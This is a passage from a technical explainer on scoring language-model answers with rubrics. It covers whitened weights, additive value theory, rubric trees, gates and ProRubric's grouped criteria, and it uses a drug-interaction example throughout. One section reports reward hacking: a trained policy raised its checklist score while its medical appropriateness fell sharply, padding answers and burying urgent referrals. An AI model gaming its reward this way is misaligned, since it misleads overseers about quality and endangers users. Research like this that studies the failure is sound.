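Multiplying this matrix by a list of ones gives 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 each for A and B, and 1 for C. Because A and B get the same value, multiplying the matrix's inverse square root by the same list gives 1/√1.9, or about 0.73, for each of them, and 1 for C. These three weights add up to about 2.45, so A and B together get 1.45 / 2.45, or 59%, of the total weight. With equal weights, they would get 67%.

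If A and B were nearly perfect copies, they should ideally count as one criterion and share 50% of the weight. But as their correlation approaches 1, the formula only reduces their combined share to about 58.6%. Using the full inverse of the matrix instead of the inverse square root would give them 51% in the example above. RRD's weights therefore still count duplicates too much, which is one reason the method also needs a filter to remove them.

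The example uses a correlation matrix, but the paper's Σ is a covariance matrix, and the two give the same weights only if all the criteria have the same variance. For example, if 50% of answers meet one yes-or-no criterion and 90% meet another, uncorrelated one, their standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.3. The second criterion then gets 1.67 times the weight of the first, only because 90% of answers meet it rather than 50%.

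The error bound concerns correlated noise, but RRD estimates Σ from the scores themselves, without labels. Two good criteria agree partly because both are right. If each picks the better answer 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, their verdicts still have a correlation of 0.36, so the formula would reduce their weight.

Shen and colleagues recommend whitened weights for open-ended tasks where many criteria matter and none dominates. For other tasks, they would let a language model assign the weights. The ibuprofen rubric is therefore a poor candidate for whitened weights, since c1 matters much more than the other criteria.

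### What the RRD experiments found

The main experiment measured how often a judge chose the better of two answers. JudgeBench has difficult pairs on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Shen and colleagues used the 350 pairs written by GPT-4o. Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) has about 10,200 pairs with human preferences. The same model wrote the rubric and judged the answers.

| Method | JudgeBench, GPT-4o | PPE, GPT-4o | JudgeBench, Llama 3.1 405B | PPE, Llama 3.1 405B |
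|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 55.6% | 67.1% | 57.4% | 66.9% |
| Rubric from the question alone | 42.9% | 55.2% | 41.5% | 56.7% |
| Rubric from sample answers | 66.8% | 64.7% | 56.0% | 65.9% |
| RRD, equal weights | 70.0% | 71.2% | 61.1% | 68.2% |
| RRD, weights from a model | 72.4% | 72.6% | 63.5% | 69.7% |
| RRD, whitened weights | 73.3% | 73.7% | 64.8% | 70.9% |

Whitened weights did best in every column, beating equal weights by 2.5 to 3.7 points and model-assigned weights by about one point. JudgeBench has only 350 pairs, which gives a standard error of around 2.4 points, so a one-point lead there could easily be chance. The PPE results, with a standard error below half a point, are better evidence that accounting for correlation helps.

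The sample answers made a larger difference than the weights. Adding them raised GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench from 42.9% to 66.8% before any splitting or filtering of criteria. Their source also mattered. RRD with whitened weights reached 73.3% using samples from both GPT-4o and Gemini, 72.4% using only Gemini's and 62.3% using only GPT-4o's. Shen and colleagues suggest that a different model's answers show the rubric writer other ways of reasoning. Since Gemini's answers alone did nearly as well as the mixture, a simpler explanation is that they were better and the rubric writer could copy correct solutions from them into the criteria.

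A further test supports the claim that whitening limits the damage from correlated criteria. When RRD continued until its filters had rejected 20 proposals instead of 15, accuracy fell from 70.0% to 66.3% with equal weights, but only from 73.3% to 73.1% with whitened weights.

Shen and colleagues also used the rubrics as rewards, training two small models on 4,000 prompts from real conversations. They used Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the group's standard deviation. On BiGGen Bench, a general test of open-ended answers, the results were:

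| Reward | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 77.9 | 67.0 |
| Rubric from sample answers | 79.2 | 66.9 |
| RRD, equal weights | 81.3 | 68.6 |
| RRD, weights from a model | 80.6 | 68.0 |
| RRD, whitened weights | 82.8 | 71.1 |

Whitened weights again did best. Model-assigned weights did worse than equal weights here, although they did better for judging pairs. The paper also reports that reward rose by up to 160% during training with RRD, compared with 10–20% with older rubric methods. That comparison is less useful because each method's reward comes from its own rubrics, so the percentages have no common scale.

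There is reasonable evidence that correcting for correlation between criteria improves a sum of points, but this does not show that points should be summed in the first place.

### When a sum of points is valid

Economists and decision analysts have studied this question for decades, usually for choices such as which house to buy or where to build an airport. Their central condition is called mutual preferential independence. It holds if, for every group of criteria, the ranking of answers that differ only on that group doesn't depend on the marks they share on the other criteria.

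The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that this condition is enough for a sum to work, provided that at least three criteria matter and that the preferences are complete, consistent and continuous. One can then find a value function for each criterion such that the totals rank everything correctly:

V = v₁(s₁) + v₂(s₂) + … + vₙ(sₙ)

Conversely, any ranking that comes from such a sum must satisfy the condition, because marks that two answers share cancel when one total is subtracted from the other. So if the condition fails even once, no choice of weights can make the sum rank every answer correctly.

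Keeney and Raiffa turned this kind of theory into a practical method in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). *Multi-criteria analysis*, a manual for government analysts, calls their book the first complete exposition of the subject. The manual advises against putting scores from 0 to 100 in a table unless the analysts will weight them properly, because the table can lead readers to think they can simply add the scores up.

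It is easy to find a violation in the ibuprofen rubric. A correct explanation improves an answer that warns of bleeding but not one that calls the combination safe, so the ranking on c2 depends on c1. In points, an expert might value the four combinations like this:

| | No explanation | Explanation | What the explanation adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Warning | 5 | 8 | 3 |

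A sum has to put the same number in both rows of the last column.

The condition covers every group of criteria because checking them one at a time can miss a dependency. Suppose the explanation is worth 3 points if the answer warns of bleeding and 1.8 if it doesn't, while the list of warning signs is always worth 2. Adding either one still improves any answer, so checking each criterion alone finds no problem. But an answer with the explanation and no list ranks above one with the list and no explanation if both warn of bleeding (3 points against 2), and below it if neither does (1.8 against 2). The ranking on c2 and c3 together depends on c1, so no sum of separate scores for each criterion can reproduce it.

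Debreu's theorem has two limits when applied to rubrics. It assumes continuous scales, and with yes-or-no marks its independence condition is still necessary for a sum to exist, but not always sufficient. The theorem also guarantees only that the sum ranks answers in the right order. GRPO uses the size of the gaps between rewards too, so a sum that ranks every answer correctly could still give too much weight to a minor improvement.

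The manual describes a public decision that went wrong partly for this reason. Analysts ranked five possible sites for nuclear waste in the United States, and the government chose the first, third and fifth for further study. Keeney then asked which three sites made the best combination. Investigating two very similar sites at once would have been wasteful, so the value of studying one site depended on which others were on the list. His analysis still excluded the fifth site, but it showed that the three highest-ranked sites are not necessarily the best set of three.

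### Two answers to the ibuprofen question

Suppose the policy writes two answers. Answer X is the dangerous one from the earlier sections, which calls the medicines safe together but gets everything else right. Answer Y says the combination raises the risk of bleeding and stops there. Neither gives a dose. The judge returns probabilities instead of a plain yes or no:

| Criterion | Weight | X: mark | X: points | Y: mark | Y: points |
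|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c1: warns of bleeding | 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| c2: explains why | 3 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| c3: lists warning signs | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| c4: gives a dose | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c5: fails to advise asking a clinician | −4 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | −3.6 |
| Total | | | 4.7 | | 1.4 |
| Reward (total ÷ 10) | | | **0.47** | | **0.14** |

The dangerous answer gets more than three times the reward of the correct one. If these were the only two answers in the group, GRPO would give X an advantage of 1 and Y an advantage of −1, and training would make answers like X more likely.

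The judge marked each criterion fairly, but adding the marks leaves out two conditions. X gets 0.42 of its 0.47 from the explanation and the warning signs, which the expert meant to reward only alongside the warning. Y loses 0.36 for not mentioning a clinician, a penalty the expert meant only for answers that give a dose. Lv and colleagues use the term "false credit propagation" for cases like these, where a criterion adds a reward or a penalty although the condition that would justify it is absent.

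If every answer about warfarin should mention a clinician, the penalty on Y is justified. But X would still be the worse answer, and it would still get the higher total score.

Raising the weight of c1 from 5 to 10 puts Y ahead, by 0.39 to 0.35, but fixes only this comparison. Early in training, every answer in a group may wrongly call the medicines safe. Whatever weight c1 has, a sum then gives the highest reward to the answer with the best explanation and the longest list of symptoms. The policy learns to write more detailed versions of the wrong answer.

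### Why removing correlation does not help

Whitened weights make the comparison worse. Suppose we use only c1, c2 and c3, and across a sample of ordinary answers c1 and c2 have a correlation of 0.9 while c3 is uncorrelated with both. The weights are then the ones from the worked example. The high correlation between c1 and c2 is plausible because most answers that explain the bleeding risk also state it.

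| Weights for c1, c2 and c3 | X | Y | X's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (1, 1, 1) | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Whitened (0.73, 0.73, 1) | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

Because c1 and c2 usually rise and fall together, the formula reduces the weight of both. But c1 is the only criterion that X fails and Y passes. The weight moves to the list of warning signs, where X does well.

Suppose instead that a sample has equal numbers of answers that give both the warning and the explanation, only the warning, only the explanation, and neither. The two scores are then uncorrelated, so if their variances are equal, whitening leaves the weights unchanged. An answer with only the explanation still gets full credit for the explanation.

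Correlation describes how marks vary across a collection of answers, while a dependency in value concerns how much the marks on a single answer are worth together. More data about the marks can't determine that combined worth, because judging it requires knowing what the criteria mean and what the user needs.

### Kinds of semantic dependency

A semantic dependency is a relation in meaning by which one criterion decides whether, or how much, another should count. Five kinds come up often enough to need names:

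- **Prerequisite:** a criterion earns full credit only if the answer also meets a more basic one. The explanation in c2 has the warning in c1 as its prerequisite.
- **Activation:** a criterion applies only if some condition holds. Giving a dose (c4) activates the penalty for not advising the user to ask a clinician (c5).
- **Alternative:** either of two criteria is enough, so meeting both earns nothing extra. An answer may tell the user to ask a doctor or to ask a pharmacist.
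- **Mutually exclusive:** an answer can't sensibly meet both criteria. On a disputed legal question, it may be acceptable to argue that a contract is valid or that it is void, but not to conclude both.
- **Compensating:** meeting one criterion partly makes up for missing another. If an answer tells the user to get help for any unusual bleeding, a list of specific signs matters less.

To measure how each kind differs from a sum, we set the value of meeting neither criterion to 0, then subtract the value of meeting each criterion alone from the value of meeting both. For a sum, the result is always 0. The point values below are again invented.

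| Relation | First only | Second only | Both | Difference from a sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Prerequisite (c1, c2) | 5 | 0 | 8 | +3 |
| Activation (c4, c5) | 0 | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| Alternative | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Mutually exclusive | 2 | 2 | 0 | −4 |
| Compensating | 2 | 2 | 3 | −1 |

Two particular criteria have a compensating relation when each becomes less valuable if the answer already meets the other. This is narrower than the decision analysts' term "compensatory", which applies to any weighted sum because strength on one criterion can always offset weakness on another at a fixed rate. X's strengths offset its dangerous advice in this broader sense.

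Mutually exclusive criteria cause a different problem when their scores are added, because only an answer that contradicts itself can earn full marks. RRD's filter for conflicting criteria would avoid this by deleting one of the two, but the rubric would then give no credit for a position that the expert considers acceptable.

Lv and colleagues work only with prerequisites and activation, and divide prerequisites into strong and weak. They give examples from medical questions:

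| Relation | More basic criterion | Dependent criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Strong prerequisite | Explains that a potassium level of 3.9 mmol/L is normal | Concludes that low potassium is probably not the main cause |
| Weak prerequisite | Suggests a muscle strain from frequent football | Adds that warm compresses may help |
| Activation | Mentions that the patient is pregnant | Wrongly recommends a medicine that is unsafe in pregnancy |
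| None | Recommends starting colon cancer screening | Mentions warm compresses for leg cramps |

If an answer misreads the test result, its conclusion about potassium has almost no support and should lose most of its credit. Warm compresses may be reasonable advice even if the answer never names the strain. The two criteria in the last row come from the same medical conversation but are unrelated.

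The pregnancy example is flawed because its condition is that the answer mentions the pregnancy. An answer that overlooks the pregnancy and recommends the unsafe medicine would therefore escape the penalty. The condition should be whether the patient is pregnant, which a judge can find in the question. For c4 and c5, the condition is rightly about the answer, because the user needs the extra caution only if the answer gives a dose. Anyone who writes an activation has to decide whether its condition is about the question or the answer.

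To see how common dependencies are, Lv and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3-8B, look for prerequisites and activations in existing rubrics. They told it not to link criteria just for sharing a topic. It found at least one link in 92% of the HealthBench rubrics, 79% of those from WritingBench, a benchmark for long-form writing, and 71% of those for PLawBench's case-analysis questions. HealthBench rubrics averaged about 11 criteria and 11 links. These counts depend on one model's judgment and leave out alternatives, exclusions and compensation.

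## Trees of criteria

A flat list can't record dependencies like these. A rubric tree links criteria by dividing a broad goal into headings and subheadings, down to the leaves, which are the specific criteria that a judge marks. Most of these links group related criteria, and few record that one criterion depends on another.

### The trees in PaperBench

Starace, Jaffe and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) built very large rubric trees for *PaperBench*, a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can replicate machine-learning research. An agent receives one of 20 papers from a 2024 conference and has to write all the code from scratch, including a script that reproduces the paper's results.

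Two research engineers drafted each tree, and colleagues reviewed it. One of the paper's authors then checked it, often over several rounds. This took weeks per paper. The writers divided each requirement until an expert who knew the paper could check each part in less than 15 minutes. The 20 trees have 8,316 leaves in total, with between 69 and 1,963 in each.

The judge first marks each leaf 1 or 0. Each heading then gets the weighted average of the scores directly below it, level by level, and the score at the top is the agent's result. A point's weight sets its importance only relative to the other points under the same heading.

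The leaves check three kinds of achievement:

| Type of leaf | What the judge checks | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 20 papers | Best human attempts, 3 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code development | The code seems to implement the method correctly | 35.4% | 72.4% |
| Execution | The code ran when someone started the script | 1.8% | 20.4% |
| Result match | The output agrees with the paper's result | 0.7% | 8.9% |

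Replication means matching a paper's results, so a tree could consist only of result leaves. Starace and colleagues added the other two types to give partial credit. Almost all of Claude's overall score of 21.0%, the highest in their main test, was partial credit for code that the agent had written but not successfully run.

The judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, marks one leaf at a time. It receives the paper, the most relevant files, the leaf's siblings, and the headings above the leaf. It reached an F1 of 0.83 against human marks, at a cost of about $66 per submission.

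### What a branch records

The ibuprofen criteria could form a small tree with two branches. The weights here are new, to keep the arithmetic simple, and the clinician criterion is a positive requirement:

| Branch (weight) | Leaf | Weight in the branch | Share of the final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The interaction (3) | Warns of bleeding (c1) | 2 | 40% |
| | Explains why (c2) | 1 | 20% |
| What to do next (2) | Lists warning signs (c3) | 1 | 20% |
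| | Advises asking a clinician | 1 | 20% |

A leaf's share of the final score is the product of the shares along its path from the top. "Explains why" has one third of a branch worth 60%, so it counts for 20%. The tree is therefore equivalent to a flat weighted sum of the four leaves and has the same weakness. Answer X from the previous section, which calls the medicines safe together but gets everything else right, scores 0.6. Answer Y, which only warns of bleeding, scores 0.4. The warning and its explanation are under the same heading, but credit for one doesn't depend on the other.

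The tree does control how much each part of the rubric counts. If a writer splits "lists warning signs" into five narrower leaves under their own subheading, the five share the original 20%. In a flat list with equal weights, they would together count five times as much as the original criterion. This matters in PaperBench, where 1,815 of the 1,963 leaves in the largest tree are execution leaves. They would make up 92% of the score in an equally weighted list, but in the tree their share depends on the weights of the headings.

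Starace and colleagues wanted to record dependencies, so they put later steps after earlier ones. For example, a leaf about a result comes after the leaves about the code that produces it. But the order doesn't show which earlier leaves a later one needs, and it doesn't affect the score. They suggest dependency graphs as a possible solution for future work. The benchmark does apply one strict dependency outside the tree, scoring every execution and result leaf 0 if the agent supplies no script.

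Other trees group criteria by subject. *WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng et al., 2025) compares pairs of web pages using trees with three main branches: what the user intended, the page's static quality and its behaviour in use. Two annotators gave the same verdict on 65% of pairs without a rubric and on 92% with one. Much of the improvement came from ties, because agreement on the remaining pairs rose only from 91.3% to 95.5%. The experiment did not test a flat list, which might have helped just as much.

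A branch can also stand for a skill. *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) groups criteria from many science questions by the capability they test, then uses the groups to steer training. For each question, the method estimates the policy's score on every relevant capability and picks the one furthest below a fixed threshold. If the policy rarely succeeds at that capability, half of the sampled answers come from a version of the policy guided by a description of it. The update can also give extra credit to answers that do well on it. The method improved scores in scientific question answering by up to 7.43 points over the starting model. Grouping is useful here because a single total cannot show that failures on different questions have a common cause. Two criteria in the same group test the same skill, but neither has to be a condition for the other.

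### Writing criteria from the top down

*From Structure to Validity* contains the most direct tests of whether trees help. Qian and colleagues sampled 750 questions from HealthBench and 750 from RubricBench. They made a reference tree for each question by using the human-written criteria as leaves and grouping related ones by hand.

In the first test, GLM-4.7-Flash wrote new criteria from the question alone, either as a flat list or as a tree, by dividing broad headings step by step. Building a tree takes several requests to the model, so Qian and colleagues also generated flat lists the same number of times and averaged the results. Two judges then checked the criteria. Coverage is the share of criteria in the human rubric that the generated criteria fully cover. Novelty is the share of generated criteria that are valid and relevant but missing from the human rubric.

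| Method | Coverage, DeepSeek judge | Coverage, Llama judge | Novelty, DeepSeek judge | Novelty, Llama judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One flat list | 52.17% | 42.11% | 9.69% | 22.37% |
| Repeated flat lists, averaged | 56.78% | 41.13% | 9.16% | 25.09% |
| Tree | 57.39% | 43.90% | 11.46% | 27.49% |

The tree did best in every column, but under the DeepSeek judge its coverage was only 0.61 points above that of the repeated lists.

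The control used by Qian and colleagues does not really establish their conclusion that the extra requests cannot explain the tree's advantage. It averages the coverage of several lists, which gives the typical result of one list and does not let one list fill the gaps in another. A stronger control would merge the repeated lists and remove duplicates. Because of the averaging, the first two rows should measure roughly the same thing, but under DeepSeek they differ by 4.61 points. This difference is hard to explain and is almost as large as the tree's lead over a single list.

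### Marking answers with a tree

The second test measured whether a tree helps a judge find mistakes. Qian and colleagues took answers that met all the human criteria and edited each to violate one or more of them. Some edited answers had one violation, some had several under the same heading, and some had several under different headings, with about 1,400 to 1,500 of each kind. The judge had to identify exactly the violated criteria, so a single false alarm counted as a failure.

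Three procedures were compared. In flat judging, the judge marked every leaf without seeing the headings above it. In path judging, it marked every leaf and saw all of those headings. In top-down routing, it first chose the branches that might contain a violation and then marked only the leaves inside them.

| Judge | Violations | Flat | Full path | Top-down routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | One | 26.84% | 30.77% | 26.78% |
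| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Several, same heading | 11.67% | 12.21% | 10.73% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Several, different headings | 23.92% | 28.18% | 16.44% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | One | 33.91% | 37.25% | 32.35% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | Several, same heading | 14.17% | 16.46% | 13.73% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | Several, different headings | 40.60% | 41.94% | 38.45% |

Showing the full path improved detection in all six settings, by 0.54 to 4.26 points. Headings can supply context that a short criterion lacks. For example, the path "Drug interaction, bleeding risk, explains why" shows what needs explaining. However, it does not include an instruction to withhold credit for the explanation when the warning is missing.

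To test whether the meaning of the headings mattered or only the extra text, Qian and colleagues replaced the intermediate headings with unrelated ones from the same level. They ran this control on two random halves of the data. The correct path did better in 11 of 12 comparisons, but never by more than two points. With DeepSeek and a single violation, the correct path was 0.13 points ahead in one half and 0.27 behind in the other, although it had beaten flat judging by 3.93 points on the full set. In that setting, something other than the headings' meaning, such as the longer prompt, probably produced most of the improvement.

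Top-down routing did worse than flat judging in all six settings, by up to 7.48 points. The ibuprofen tree shows how this can happen. Suppose someone edits a good answer to remove its list of warning signs:

1. The judge looks at the two main headings, "The interaction" and "What to do next", and decides which might contain a violation.
2. The answer still tells the user to ask a clinician, so "What to do next" looks fine.
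3. The judge skips that branch and never marks "lists warning signs".
4. The missing list goes unnoticed, even though the judge might easily have spotted it if asked about that leaf directly.

The problem grows when violations are spread across branches, because the judge has to select every faulty branch. If there are three and it detects each one 95% of the time, with independent errors, it will detect all three only 86% of the time. It can then make further mistakes on the leaves. Routing does have a small benefit, because a skipped leaf can't cause a false alarm. That may be why routing barely hurt DeepSeek's performance when there was only one violation.

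Starace and colleagues tried a related way to save money. Below a chosen depth, they merged everything in a branch into one long requirement, which the judge scored between 0 and 1. On one submission, this cut the cost of grading to about a tenth and changed the total score only slightly. But mistakes on different leaves can cancel out in the total, and they found cases where the method worked badly.

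### Combining scores up the tree

For the third test, Qian and colleagues kept the same leaves and judge's marks and changed only how they combined the scores. They measured how often the answer that people preferred got the higher score. The whitened weights, which come from Shen and colleagues, reduce the influence of correlated criteria.

| Combination | DeepSeek judge | Llama judge |
|---|---|---|
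| Flat weighted sum | 73.20% | 73.00% |
| Tree | 72.60% | 71.33% |
| Flat, whitened weights | 72.20% | 73.27% |
| Tree, whitened weights | 72.53% | 71.33% |

The tree did not help with either judge. Its disadvantage may be due to chance, because even with 1,500 pairs, an accuracy near 73% has a standard error of 1.1 points. Whitening did not help consistently either, although it had improved results in Shen and colleagues' own experiments.

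Qian and colleagues take this as a sign that the choice of criteria matters more than how the final score is calculated, which is reasonable for the calculations they tried. But passing weights through a hierarchy only produces another set of leaf weights, as in the ibuprofen tree. The experiment compared several weighted sums and did not include a rule that withholds credit when a more basic criterion fails.

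### ARTS-Hybrid

Qian and colleagues used these findings to design ARTS-Hybrid, which builds a tree to find criteria but scores its leaves as a flat list. It starts with "overall response quality" and repeatedly picks the most promising point to divide. A model rates each point's importance from 1 to 5, and the priority is:

priority = importance × 0.85^depth

A point with importance 5 two levels down has a priority of 3.6, so it comes before a point with importance 4 one level down, which has a priority of 3.4. If a point is already a single, checkable requirement, it becomes a leaf. Otherwise, a model proposes ways to divide it. ARTS-Hybrid rejects divisions that do not fit the question and chooses among the rest by their marks on six sample answers, as in the calibration experiment described earlier. The tree can have at most three levels and 16 leaves. After a final check for gaps and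 duplicates, a model weights each leaf directly.

When choosing how to divide a point, ARTS-Hybrid combines the leaves' scores in a way that stays close to the lowest one:

combined score = (average of score^(−8))^(−1/8)

Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 combine to about 0.11, compared with an ordinary average of 0.5. This low result fits the instruction to the model that every child should be a necessary part of its parent. But the finished rubric uses a weighted sum, so an answer can make up for missing one necessary part by doing well on another.

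In the paper's example, one leaf is probably a prerequisite for another. For a school question about the book *Hidden Figures*, one leaf requires the answer to explain how an article connects to Chapter One, and another requires it to support that connection with details from the article. The details have little value if the answer never makes the connection, but the two leaves are scored separately.

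ARTS-Hybrid chose the preferred answer more often than the other methods on five of six benchmark sets, beating the next best by 0.6 to 2.4 points. Its advantage in training was smaller. In the training test described earlier, its rubrics raised Qwen3-4B's HealthBench score by only 0.79 points, to 38.93, when the model reasoned before answering. Rubrics from OpenRubrics gave 38.33, and those from Q-World, another method that divides criteria hierarchically, gave 37.64. The same small model, Qwen2.5-7B, graded answers for both the training reward and the final test, so part of the gain could come from Qwen3-4B learning to fit that judge's grading.

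These comparisons do not isolate the benefit of the tree. Qian and colleagues tested the method without the check on meaning and, separately, without sample answers, but they did not compare the tree with a flat search that had the same checks and the same number of requests.

### Trees with prerequisites

The experiments support using headings to write criteria and to give the judge context, but they don't test prerequisite links, because the reference trees group criteria by related meaning. The edited answers also tend to exclude the most relevant cases, because Qian and colleagues kept an answer only if the intended marks changed and all the others stayed the same. For example, removing the bleeding warning from an ibuprofen answer may leave the explanation that followed it with nothing to explain. If the mark for the explanation changed too, they would revise or discard the answer. A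 proper test would need answers that meet a dependent criterion but fail the one it depends on, along with people's judgments of how much credit the answers deserve.

A tree can contain dependencies if its authors write them in. *Mind2Web 2* (2025) does this for 130 web-search tasks, with trees of 50 nodes on average. Its authors can mark a point as critical, and a heading's score then follows these rules:

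- If any critical point below it scores less than 1, the heading scores 0.
- If all the critical points score 1, the heading gets the average of the other points.
- If there are no other points, it scores 1.

*CAP* (2026), a newer benchmark for agents that browse several websites, uses the same rules. *Mind2Web 2* also lets rubric writers mark the points under a heading as sequential, so that if an answer fails one, the later ones are not evaluated. This suits a task such as finding a paper and then its first author's email address, where an address from the wrong paper is useless.

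Here are the possible scores for the interaction branch of the ibuprofen tree, assuming that a criterion the judge skips earns nothing:

| Rule for the branch | Explanation only (X) | Warning only (Y) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Warning is critical | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Warning, then explanation in sequence | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Making the warning critical removes the undeserved credit, but Y also gets no credit, because meeting a critical point only allows other points to earn credit. The sequence comes closer to what the expert wanted.

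X still beats Y overall, by 0.4 to 0.3, because its warning signs and its advice to ask a clinician are in the other branch. Moving both leaves into the interaction branch, after the warning, would put Y ahead by 0.25 to 0. But each leaf has only one place in a tree, so this doesn't work when a criterion depends on points under several headings.

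## Gates, joint requirements and executable rules

A fixed rule can connect criteria anywhere in a rubric, even under different headings. The simplest rule is a gate, which cancels or caps a score when a condition fails. Developers can also require several criteria to be met together, write the scoring as a program, or turn the rubric into a graph of small operations.

### Cancelling the reward when an essential criterion fails

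*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a gate to train a model that answers questions about images. Its rubrics label each criterion as essential or additional and give it a weight from 1 to 3. If a criterion has a known target value, such as a number or a time, a language model extracts the value from the answer and a program checks it. A judge scores the other criteria 0, 0.5 or 1.

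The reward starts as a weighted sum of these scores. The gate then sets it to zero in either of two cases:

- at least one essential criterion scores below 0.5
- at least two essential criteria are only partly met, with scores from 0.5 up to but not including 1

A separate check also sets the reward to zero if the answer gets stuck repeating itself or mixes languages.

Suppose c1, the bleeding warning, is the only essential criterion in the ibuprofen rubric. Answer X, which calls the two medicines safe together, fails c1 and now earns nothing. Answer Y keeps its points for the warning, because an essential criterion earns credit itself, unlike a critical point in *Mind2Web 2*. But the gate doesn't record which criteria depend on the warning. It also cancels X's credit for advising the user to ask a clinician, which is good advice even without the warning.

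Another difficulty comes from a step before the gate. Many answers get nearly the same score on a criterion, so Yu and colleagues stretch the scores within each group of answers to make small differences count. The new range depends on whether the group's lowest and highest scores clear a threshold. These examples apply their formula with a threshold of 0.5:

| Lowest and highest score in the group | New range | Effect on one answer |
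|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.9 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.6 becomes 0.5, which counts as partly met |
| 0.4 and 0.9 | 0 to 1 | 0.6 becomes 0.4, which closes the gate |
| 0.1 and 0.4 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.4 becomes 0.5, which counts as partly met |

The limits on the range prevent a group of uniformly poor answers from reaching full credit. But a score of 0.6 can pass in one group and fail in another, and the best of several failing answers can pass the gate.

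The researchers trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, an open model that accepts images, on three public question sets. They compared their method with ordinary RLVR, which checks only the final answer. The scores are averages over 15 benchmarks, and the model scored 73.5 before this training.

| Training questions | RLVR | Robust Rubric Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 |
| OpenMMR | 76.4 | 78.1 |
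| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 |

These gains of 0.8 to 1.7 points come from the whole system, including the extra criteria, the programmed checks, the stretched scores and a specially trained judge. The ablation study varies the judge but not the gate, so it does not show how much the gate contributed. Yu and colleagues also chose which version of each trained model to report by its average score on the same 15 benchmarks, which slightly inflates all six scores.

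### Higher scores, worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives more direct evidence of what happens without such rules. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions from RubricHub, with the usual weighted sum as the reward, and scored its HealthBench answers in two ways. The checklist score uses criteria written for each question, as the training reward did. The appropriateness score uses general criteria that physicians agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the judge for both scores.

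Training raised the checklist score from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. Appropriateness fell in every repeated run and with the larger Qwen3-8B. The trained policy wrote about four times as much as before. Its reply to the message "My baby has a fever" was 10,900 characters long and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, including one against burying the referral in a long text.

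Judges given no rubric also rated the answers worse after training. Among pairs with a clear winner, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model's answer 66% of the time, and GPT-5.6-luna chose it 94% of the time.

The policy's behaviour makes sense given the reward, because in a long checklist a correct decision about urgency may earn no more than a reminder to drink water, which is much easier to write. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* earlier reported a similar reversal and attributed it to rubrics that leave out important faults. The newer study instead attributes the reversal to adding up points, and proposes a method, ProRubric, to limit it.

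### Groups that must hold together

ProRubric divides a checklist into two to five groups and pays for a group only when the answer meets all of its criteria. If each mark is 1 or 0, and avoiding a fault counts as 1, the formula is:

group score = product of the marks in the group

reward = sum of (group weight × group score) ÷ sum of the group weights

A group's weight is the sum of its criteria's weights, ignoring minus signs. This changes what the policy gains from one more criterion. If we assume that the marks are independent, the expected gain is:

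the group's share of the total weight × the probability that the answer meets every other criterion in the group

Suppose one ibuprofen group contains the warning (c1, weight 5) and the explanation (c2, weight 3), and another contains the warning signs (c3, weight 2) and the clinician criterion (c5, weight −4, counted as 4). The first group has 8 of the 14 points, or 57%. With a weighted sum, the explanation adds 3/14, or 0.21, to the score. With groups, it adds an average of 0.06 for a policy that gives the warning 10% of the time and 0.51 for one that gives it 90% of the time. A policy therefore gains little reward from improving its explanations until it has learned to give the warning.

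The joint requirement also makes credit for the warning depend on the explanation, which the expert did not intend. If the policy rarely explains anything, learning to give the warning adds little reward, because the group usually stays incomplete. A prerequisite would make only the explanation depend on the warning.

X fails the first group but completes the second, so its reward is 6/14, or 0.43. Y gives the vital warning but completes neither group, so its reward is 0. X, the dangerous answer, now beats Y by more than it did under the original sum.

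ProRubric can correct this with a failure clause, a sentence naming something that makes the whole group fail. If both groups had the clause "fails if the answer calls the combination safe", X would also get 0, but Y would still get no credit for its warning.

In practice, ProRubric uses DeepSeek-V4-Pro to sort the 20 to 30 criteria for a question into groups and rewrite each group as a paragraph that ends with a failure clause. The judge then gives one yes-or-no verdict per paragraph, and ProRubric does not calculate the product. An automatic check ensures that every criterion belongs to exactly one group, but not that the paragraph is correct.

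Before training, the researchers edited the model's answers to 300 medical questions and recorded how each reward changed, in points out of 100. The middle column uses ProRubric's groups with the original wording and no failure clauses.

| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Same criteria in groups | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
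| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

With the weighted sum, a policy could delete its key advice, mention one more medical term, and gain about six points. Grouping removes the reward for mentioning terms, and the failure clauses heavily penalize the needless test. But even under ProRubric, deleting the key advice lowers the score by only 2.2 points, hardly more than a harmless paraphrase changes it.

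### What the ProRubric experiments establish

The main experiments trained Qwen3-4B three times with each reward:

| Reward | Appropriateness | Checklist score |
|---|---|---|
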